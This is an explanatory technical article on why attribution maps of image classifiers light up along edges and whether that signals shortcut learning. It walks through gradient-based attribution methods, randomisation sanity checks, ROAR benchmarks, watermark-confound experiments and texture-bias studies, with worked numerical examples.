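# Suppressing edge-based shortcuts in image classifiers through attribution-based regularisation

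## What are attribution maps, edges and shortcuts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Training on labelled examples sets the program's internal numbers, but there are often millions of them, so people can't find the reasons for a score just by reading them. An attribution map is one attempt to recover those reasons. It is an array the size of the image that gives each pixel a value for its contribution to one of the classifier's scores. Developers usually display it as a heat map over the image, and the bright parts often run along the outlines of objects.

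Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. For a duck on a lake, the attribution map is bright along the duck's outline and dark over most of its body. The developer could discourage this pattern by retraining with an attribution penalty, an extra term in the training loss, but whether to do so depends on what the bright outline means.

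### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values and a colour image as three such grids. A convolutional classifier passes these grids through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the grid, and at each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. An activation function then transforms the results. This is very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids. In the lecture slides of Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), convolution and pooling extract features from the image, and fully connected layers at the end turn those features into class scores. Course notes from TU Delft give typical sizes for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories.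 Twelve filters produce twelve grids of 32 by 32, pooling reduces these to 16 by 16, and the last layer outputs ten scores.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write such a network as a single formula, which works because a convolution is itself a matrix multiplication:

$$f(x)=W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

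Each $W$ is a layer's weights, each $b$ its constant terms, and $\phi$ the activation function. Without $\phi$, the network would reduce to one weighted sum of the pixels, and attribution would be easy. When $\phi$ is a ReLU, a pixel's effective weight depends on which units are active, which in turn depends on the rest of the image.

### Four ways to score a pixel

Write $f(x)$ for the score of one class. The **input gradient** is the derivative of that score (or, in some uses, of the training loss) with respect to each pixel:

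$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It gives the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. **Gradient times input** multiplies this by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input comes from linear models, where people routinely inspect each coefficient times its feature value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accept it as a reasonable starting point but show that it fails when the output saturates, meaning that it stops changing as the input increases. For example, the output of the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if the input went back to 0.

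Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, uses a baseline image $x'$, often all black, that stands for the absence of the evidence. The method averages the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is one half, the difference is 2, and the attribution comes out at 1, exactly the change in output. That is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfy **completeness**, meaning that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output:

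$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

The baseline brings its own difficulty. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, point out that with an all-black baseline, black pixels can never light up. The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero for them, however much they matter. **Expected gradients** avoid the choice of a single baseline by averaging over baselines drawn from the training data $D$:

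$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

As an example, let the model be linear, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$, and let the image have two pixels, $x=(0.8,\,0.5)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The output is $2.4-1.0=1.4$. A black baseline has output 0 and a white one has output 1. For expected gradients, suppose that the training data contain only these two baseline images, equally often.

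| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum | Output minus baseline output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 | none (no baseline) |
| Gradient times input | 2.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 (black) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected gradients | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 (average baseline output 0.5) |

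The input gradients do not sum to the output, and they do not have to. Gradient times input does sum to the output here, but only because this model is linear, has no constant term and outputs zero for a black image. Expected gradients give pixel 2 an attribution of zero because its value, 0.5, equals its average across the training images. In a linear model, this method measures how far a pixel's value is from its average.

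A reader who checks this against Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, will find a different formula. For a linear model they print integrated gradients as $(x-x')\odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The one half is a slip. It comes from a stray $\alpha$ inside the integral, whereas the gradient of a linear function is simply $w$ at every point of the path. The correct result is $(x-x')\odot w$. With the extra half, the two attributions in the black-baseline row would be 1.2 and −0.5, and their sum of 0.7 would break completeness. (A constant factor does not change which pixels look bright, so the error does no damage to their visual comparisons.)

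Completeness is a weak guarantee because it is only one equation, while an attribution map has as many unknowns as the image has pixels. Infinitely many maps therefore satisfy it, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, for $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first variable, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing attributes one half to each. Both attributions are complete, and there is no true map to compare them against. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

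### What an edge detector computes

An edge is a place where image intensity changes sharply, whether or not an object ends there. Edge detectors find edges by comparing neighbouring pixels. In one dimension, the core of the Sobel filter is $[1,0,-1]$, which subtracts a pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The one-dimensional Laplace filter, $[1,-2,1]$, adds the two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself. Here are their outputs for the four inner pixels of three short rows; the end pixels have no output because they lack a neighbour.

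| Row of pixels | Sobel, one-dimensional | Laplace, one-dimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Step: 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 40, 40, 0 | 0, 40, −40, 0 |
| Thin line: 10, 10, 50, 10, 10, 10 | 40, 0, −40, 0 | 40, −80, 40, 0 |
| Ramp: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both filters give zero where the row is flat. At the step, the Sobel output peaks, while the Laplace output switches from positive to negative, crossing zero at the edge. The thin line is two edges back to back with almost no interior, so nearly everything that distinguishes it from its surroundings is edge. On the ramp, which could be gentle shading across a wall, the Sobel filter still responds but the Laplace filter does not.

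On a full image, the Sobel filter becomes a pair of 3 by 3 grids, one for horizontal change and one for vertical, and the Laplace filter compares each pixel with its four nearest neighbours:

$$\text{Sobel}_x=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{bmatrix}\qquad \text{Sobel}_y=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad \text{Laplace}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

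Edge strength is then $\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$, where $G_x$ and $G_y$ are the two Sobel outputs. Applying a threshold to that strength gives an edge map. The map depends on the photograph and the threshold, but not on the classifier.

An object boundary is the outline of an object in the scene. It usually produces an edge, but many edges have other causes. Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978) observed that some intensity differences mark the boundaries of surfaces and others only shadows, and the textbook *Computer Vision* (2000) likewise traces contrast edges to either surface boundaries or changes in illumination. Surface markings also produce edges. MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a textbook chapter, filters a photograph of a zebra at several scales. The fine filter picks out the stripes, while the coarse one mostly picks out the animal's outline, so how closely edges match object boundaries depends partly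 on the filter's scale. A boundary can also produce hardly any edge, as with a white gull against an overcast sky.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to separate them and did well on new images with the same layout. When position no longer matched category, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes.

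A classifier could sort those training images correctly by at least three rules: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on test images drawn from the same source, so only images that differ systematically from these can reveal which rule the classifier learned. Nothing in the data marks shape as the right rule, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

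The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) includes this human choice in its formal definition of a shortcut. For a given task, someone designates some of the input features as relevant. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature instead of the relevant ones. The survey's running example is the same waterbird task. In nature, waterbirds appear more often over water, so the background predicts the label even in perfectly collected data, but the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to classify the habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious cue. Other spurious correlations come from how people collected the images, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

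Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on changed data, while the survey defines it by whether the task called for the feature. The two definitions mostly agree in practice, since features outside the task are the ones likely to stop working on other data. But both need a person to decide either which changes matter or which features count. Edges require this judgement because some are part of what a duck looks like, such as the edge of its bill, and others are not, such as the edge of a photographer's signature.

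### Bright, relied on, harmful

A bright outline in an attribution map doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier uses edges, and using edges isn't necessarily a problem.

Reliance on a cue is how much altering or removing it changes the classifier's output, measured without an attribution map. A classifier can rely heavily on a cue that is dark on the map. In the two-pixel model, for example, a black second pixel has zero attribution under a black baseline, yet turning it white would lower the score by 2.

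A pixel can also have a large attribution even when removing it alone wouldn't change the output. An example is the two-pixel version of the saturated function, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, with both pixels white and a black baseline. Integrated gradients give each pixel an attribution of 0.5, but removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough. Similarly, if a classifier can recognise a duck by either its outline or its plumage, the outline could be bright in the attribution map even though erasing it would change the output little.

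Altering or removing pixels to measure a model's reliance on a cue may produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this problem and report that no empirical test they could think of separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method. Natural-looking changes (a real duck on real grass) are therefore better evidence of reliance than grey patches.

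Whether a classifier's reliance on a feature is harmful depends on the task and on the conditions in which the classifier will be used, so even an accurate measurement of reliance can't establish harm by itself. For example, relying heavily on water is a mistake when the task is to identify birds but appropriate when it is to identify habitats.

The bright outline in the developer's map of the duck could have three explanations. First, it may come largely from the attribution method, since some methods produce pictures that resemble an edge detector's output, and there may then be no edge problem to fix. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in anyone who takes the highlighted edges for an explanation. Second, the classifier may really use the outline because it shows the shape of the bill and body. A penalty that weakened this reliance would weaken the cue the developer wanted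 the classifier to use. Third, the classifier may use the contrast between dark feathers and bright water, which vanishes once the duck walks onto a lawn. In that case, changing the training could be worthwhile. The map looks the same in all three cases, so the developer would learn more from the classifier's scores on photographs of ducks on grass and of landbirds in front of lakes.

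## Why do attribution maps light up along edges?

One possible cause of the bright outline around the developer's duck was the attribution method itself. An untrained network is a good way to test this, because it has learned nothing and its attribution maps can still show edges.

### Edges from an untrained layer

Adebayo and colleagues worked through about the smallest convolutional network possible. One 3 by 3 filter $w$ with random weights slides over a greyscale image, and the network applies a ReLU and adds up the results (sum-pooling) to get a single output $l(x)$. Call the unit at position $(i,j)$ active, and write $a_{ij}=1$, when its filter result is positive. Otherwise $a_{ij}=0$. The input gradient is then

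$$\frac{\partial l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i-k,\,j-m}\,w_{km}$$

(Adebayo and colleagues print plus signs in the subscripts of $a$. That form suits a filter that one flips before sliding it; the minus signs suit an unflipped one.)

The pixel values do not appear in this formula. They affect the gradient only by determining which of the nine units around a pixel are active. In a flat area, neighbouring units receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive, and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some units switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

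One dimension is enough to see it. Take a row of eight pixels with a step in the middle, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and lay the filter $(-1,0,1)$ over it with a bias of 0.5. Each unit computes its right neighbour minus its left neighbour, plus 0.5. Ignoring the ends of the row (as though the flat parts continued), the results are:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
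| Filter result with bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active unit? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Pixel 3 is the right neighbour of unit 2 and the left neighbour of unit 4, so brightening it raises unit 2 and lowers unit 4. In a flat area both units are active and the two changes cancel. Here the step has switched unit 4 off, so only the rise in unit 2 counts, and the gradient is 1.

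The bias works like the threshold of an edge detector. A step lower than 0.5 doesn't switch anything off, so it doesn't show up on the map. Above 0.5, the gradient doesn't depend on the height of the step.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that edges will be visible in the map, but with a single filter, whether they are depends on the direction of the step. If the row instead rises from 0 to 1, the two middle units come out at 1.5, every unit stays active, and the gradient is zero everywhere, so the edge doesn't show up in the map. A real layer has dozens of filters, so most edges will probably switch off some units, but the effect is less automatic than it looks from the formula. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" the same principle applies to a stack of layers.

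The map in this example is accurate, since brightening pixel 3 would raise the network's output and brightening pixel 2 wouldn't. But the network is untrained, so the map's bright edges can't be evidence of a learned cue.

### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and integrated gradients have a second source of edges. Both contain a factor that comes straight from the picture, $x_i$ in one and $x_i-x'_i$ in the other, and that factor copies the picture's light and dark onto the map whatever the gradient is. It also blanks out every pixel that equals the baseline, the problem that Erion and colleagues raised about black baselines. The four pixels around the step show both effects:

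| Method | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The halves arise because the step grows from zero to full height along the path, and the middle units switch off halfway. Completeness still holds, but only if one includes the attributions at the ends of the row. The last two rows of the table use the same network and image, yet the bright line moves from the light side of the edge to the dark side. For a dark duck on bright water, a black baseline would highlight the water along the outline, and a white one would highlight the feathers.

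To see how strong this effect is, Adebayo and colleagues kept an image fixed and multiplied it by two different random vectors in place of real gradients. They report that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially for images with many zero pixels. For example, suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Random gradients of 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6 give products of 0, −0.07 and 0.54, while a second random set, −0.5, 0.9 and −0.8, gives 0, 0.09 and −0.72. Both maps rank the pixels from brightest to darkest by absolute value, but their orders are opposite when signs are included. Over the thousands of pixels in a real image, random signs agree about as often as they disagree, so the signed correlation between the two maps is near zero while the unsigned one stays high.

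### What happened when the weights were random

Adebayo and colleagues then tested whole networks, mainly Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the input, and compared the attribution map after each stage with the original. They repeated the test on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

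The methods included the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and several others. **Guided backprop** computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. **Grad-CAM** weights each grid of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds them into a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the guided backprop map. **SmoothGrad** averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image.

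A second test shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights. A network can still reach over 95 per cent accuracy on such data by memorising it, but it does no better than chance on new images. If its attribution map looks like that of a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing what links the image to its label.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
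|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, became more disconnected |
| Guided backprop | No change | Changed somewhat, still covered most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Digit still visible, signs changed |

Guided Grad-CAM maps didn't change under random weights either. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backprop to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, then to the same architecture with completely random weights, and the two maps were practically indistinguishable. Guided backprop and its variants also produced the maps that most resembled an edge detector's output. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the maps from guided backprop and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

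In the integrated gradients maps, the bird in the test photograph remained recognisable after many stages of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important, also stayed high when it was calculated on absolute values. With signs included, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. As in the three-pixel example, the magnitudes come from the picture and the signs from the weights, and the usual heat map shows only the magnitudes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) repeated the test for gradient times input on another network, VGG-19, and the bird's structure again survived whichever layer was randomised.

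Even methods whose maps changed could keep some edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad's map turns into a noisy edge detector, rather than pure noise, as the weights become random. The one-layer analysis would suggest much the same.

### The case against the randomisation tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that an attribution map should depend on the model's weights. But they argue that how much the map changes when the weights are randomised is a poor measure of quality.

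Their first argument concerns noise. One common score for comparing two maps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, which contains this factor for each patch:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If one of the maps is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that produced random noise regardless of the network would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain the input gradient's good result.

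The other argument, which matters more for edges, is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, whether random or trained, so the pixel should stay dark on the map. Places with strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that weak activations outweigh strong ones under random weights. If the strong ones are equally numerous and at least five times as large, the formula gives a probability of at most about 6 per cent.

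They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomising the rest. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. Both before and after randomisation, the maps highlighted the outline of a fish, the contours of fingers and a golf flagstick, while lake, skin and grass stayed dark. On this account, an outline that survives randomisation may correctly reflect a network that is still partly intact. In a network with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that one layer may hardly change the output, so the map shouldn't change much either.

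The defence doesn't cover the end of the test, when no trained layers were left and guided backprop's map still looked the same. The one-layer example suggests that convolution and ReLU alone could produce edges at that point. If so, the map would be faithful to the architecture but useless for finding out what the network had learned in training.

Binder and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the 2018 ranking. They tested three convolutional classifiers on the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, blurring the 30 regions of each image that an attribution map scored highest. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backprop, which had done very badly in the 2018 ranking, lowered the class score more than blurring those chosen by the input gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The two results may be compatible because objects in photographs tend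 to have more detail than their surroundings, so a method that acts mostly as an edge detector will often pick out the object. The test also favours edges because blurring a patch of plain sky leaves it unchanged.

Other objections concern the details. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that integrated gradients pass if signed values are compared, and that other researchers found a method's result could change with the task or the network. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which extends a workshop paper by Hedström and colleagues, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), proposes two fixes. One averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that a method can't score well through noise alone. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a test of whether the map's complexity, measured by its entropy, increases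 once every weight is random. A method that only traced edges would fail this test because its map would be equally complex before and after.

The 2018 tests are still useful as a pass-or-fail check, which is also how Binder and colleagues would use them, but they don't support a ranking of the methods that passed. Guided backprop's failure is hard to explain away. The finding that integrated gradients keep the shape of the image also holds, but only for unsigned maps.

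### An edge filter as competitor

A different test compares attribution maps directly with an edge detector. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The researchers ranked the pixels of every image by attribution, replaced the top fraction with the average colour, and trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. If the top-ranked pixels carry the information needed for classification, the new classifier should do badly.

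When 90 per cent of pixels were removed at random, a classifier trained on intact ImageNet images fell to 0.5 per cent accuracy. Retraining on the damaged images raised accuracy to 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent on clean data. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the damaged images were unlike the training images, not because information was lost.

Hooker and colleagues included two pixel rankings that don't depend on any classifier. One was random, and the other used a Sobel filter to remove the strongest edges first. The table gives accuracy after removing 90 per cent of pixels and retraining, averaged over five runs. Lower accuracy means the ranking found more of the information. Birdsnap is a dataset of bird species, and Food 101 is a dataset of dishes.

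| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |

Hooker and colleagues report that all three attribution methods did worse than the Sobel filter, and the Sobel filter worse than a random ranking, at every fraction of pixels they removed. Their numbers show some exceptions. With half the pixels removed on Food 101, guided backprop's ranking brought accuracy down to 77.25 per cent, a larger drop than the Sobel filter's (to 78.91) but a smaller one than the random ranking's (to 75.80). With a tenth removed, guided backprop also beat the random ranking by a small margin on all three datasets.

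Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a classifier may lose very little accuracy when a thin line of them is missing. The Sobel row therefore doesn't show that edges carry little information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained classifier can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. This could be a serious problem for an edge ranking, because greying out the strongest edges draws the duck's outline in grey.

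The shape of the removed area also affects the score. In a CIFAR-10 version of the test, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's map made it score as well as the two best methods. Signs matter here too, as Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the attributions, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, lifted all three methods slightly above chance. Squaring SmoothGrad's noisy gradients before averaging them improved the result far more, with ImageNet accuracy falling to 11.09 per cent at 90 per cent removal. Removing the pixels those maps ranked highest appeared to remove whole objects.

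So ROAR shows that a map can depend on the classifier's weights and still identify the informative pixels less well than a fixed edge filter. It provides much weaker evidence about edges themselves, because the test penalises thin, scattered selections of pixels, and edges are thin.

### The watermark experiments

Unlike these tests, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used a cue that the experimenters planted themselves, and it provides the most direct evidence on why salient structures light up.

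In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark did turn out to be a shortcut. Clark and colleagues started from this celebrated success for attribution maps and asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and text covered the top of the image in 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, the watermark appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random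 starts on each of five splits of the data.

The check for a shortcut used the classifiers' performance, not attribution maps. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat picture. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermark |
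|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data lost 13 points once the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut. The balanced networks performed almost the same on all three test sets. If attribution maps show what a classifier has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in the confounded networks' maps than in the balanced networks' maps.

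Clark and colleagues tried five methods: integrated gradients, two variants of LRP (called ε and αβ), deconvolution, which is the forerunner of guided backprop, and Gradient SHAP, a close relative of expected gradients that they ran with an all-zero baseline. For comparison they also applied a Laplace filter to the photographs. They took absolute values and divided the average attribution on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means that the watermark is no brighter than anything else. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

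| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (no classifier) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels averaged between about 1.0 and 1.25 in every case. The watermark was bright for networks that used it as a shortcut, nearly as bright for networks trained on watermarks that didn't predict the class, and brightest for networks trained on images without watermarks.

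Clark and colleagues measured this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in these ratios that a factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45 to 67 per cent, depending on the method, while whether the training had been confounded or balanced accounted for at most 3 per cent. (Comparing all three kinds of training raises the latter to between 8 and 31 per cent, mostly because of the networks trained without watermarks.) The confounded networks had slightly higher ratios with every method, and the difference was statistically significant, but it is far too small to help somebody looking at a single map.

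The unusually bright maps of the third group may not be purely artefacts. Those networks scored 89.8 on clean pictures and 84.7 when most of the dogs had a watermark, so the watermark altered their outputs, apparently by making dogs look more like cats. The balanced group's maps are harder to explain, because its performance hardly changed. Clark and colleagues note that a network may process the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. A map showing this computation would be faithful, even though the network was not using the watermark as a shortcut.

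#### Edges or brightness?

A pale watermark has sharp edges and also makes pixels brighter. To separate these two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. Inversion preserves the information in the photographs and the absolute output of a Laplace filter, and the networks performed as well as before.

For deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark stayed bright, as expected of methods that respond to edges. For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, it became darker than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients showed the same darkening for the confounded and balanced networks, but no visible shift for the third group. This fits the multiplication effect, because a pale watermark under the inverted code is close to zero, which is also the baseline, so the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ removes much of it. The apparent sensitivity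 of these three methods to edges was largely sensitivity to large input values.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested a shortcut with no local structure, the lightness of the image. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The shortcut was stronger than in the first experiment, and networks trained on confounded data fell from an AUROC of 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced data. Yet with four of the five methods, attribution on the lightness channel was higher for bright test images and lower for dark ones, however the network had been trained. Deconvolution behaved roughly as a method should if it tracks learning, showing an effect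 of lightness only in the confounded networks, where both dark and bright pictures had slightly raised values.

#### How far the result reaches

In each study, Clark and colleagues tested only one architecture, a small network with three convolutional layers, and ran every attribution method on its default settings. They didn't test the plain input gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best in the 2018 randomisation tests. They also took absolute values throughout, the step that made integrated gradients appear insensitive to the weights in 2018. Signed maps might better distinguish the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

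The comparison of $R^2$ values also depends on how strong each manipulation was. The watermark was either conspicuous or absent, whereas the confounding was partial, at 80 per cent against 20. A fainter watermark would probably have lowered the first $R^2$, and a perfect confound might have raised the second. Clark and colleagues also didn't control the cats and dogs themselves, so they can't rule out that the animals were sometimes as bright as the watermark.

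Still, two groups of networks differed in a shortcut that accounted for 13 points of AUROC, and five popular methods gave them almost the same maps. For these methods and similar networks, a bright watermark is therefore very weak evidence of a shortcut, and there is little reason to think a bright outline would be better evidence.

### Telling the causes apart

A bright edge in the developer's attribution map of the duck could come from the attribution method, from strong contrast in the photograph, or from the classifier actually relying on the duck's outline. These causes can occur together, but they lead to different predictions.

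If the bright line moves from the water to the feathers when the developer swaps a black baseline for a white one, then multiplying by the image is shaping it. If the line still appears when the network's weights are random, then a high-contrast boundary and a stack of convolutions are enough to produce it without any learning. Neither result would rule out that the classifier relies on the duck's outline. A network that depended heavily on the outline could give the same results, because the method and the contrast would still affect its maps.

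## Do image classifiers rely on edges, and when is that a shortcut?

A developer can check whether a classifier uses the duck's outline by altering the photographs and seeing how the scores change, without using an attribution map. The developer can reduce a photograph to its edges to see whether they are enough for recognition, or break up the edges and keep the rest to see whether the classifier needs them. Researchers have tried versions of both tests, and the results seem at first to conflict.

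### Silhouettes, line drawings and a cat with elephant skin

According to the traditional account, the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges and the later layers assemble them into shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this account on people and on four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and kept only those that all four networks classified correctly. They then filled in the objects to make black silhouettes and used an edge detector to make line drawings. The networks recognised far fewer of the silhouettes than people did, and the gap was wider for the drawings.

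So edges alone weren't enough for these networks. They may still have used edges in ordinary photographs, though. Line drawings differ from photographs in almost every way, and the networks weren't trained on any, a problem Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Line drawings also omit which side of an edge is lighter and by how much, and convolutional filters respond to both.

Their main experiment therefore used images that looked more like photographs. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. ResNet-50 classified one of these, a cat with elephant skin, as an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for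 ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the training images had biased these networks towards texture. To show this, they restyled all of ImageNet after randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

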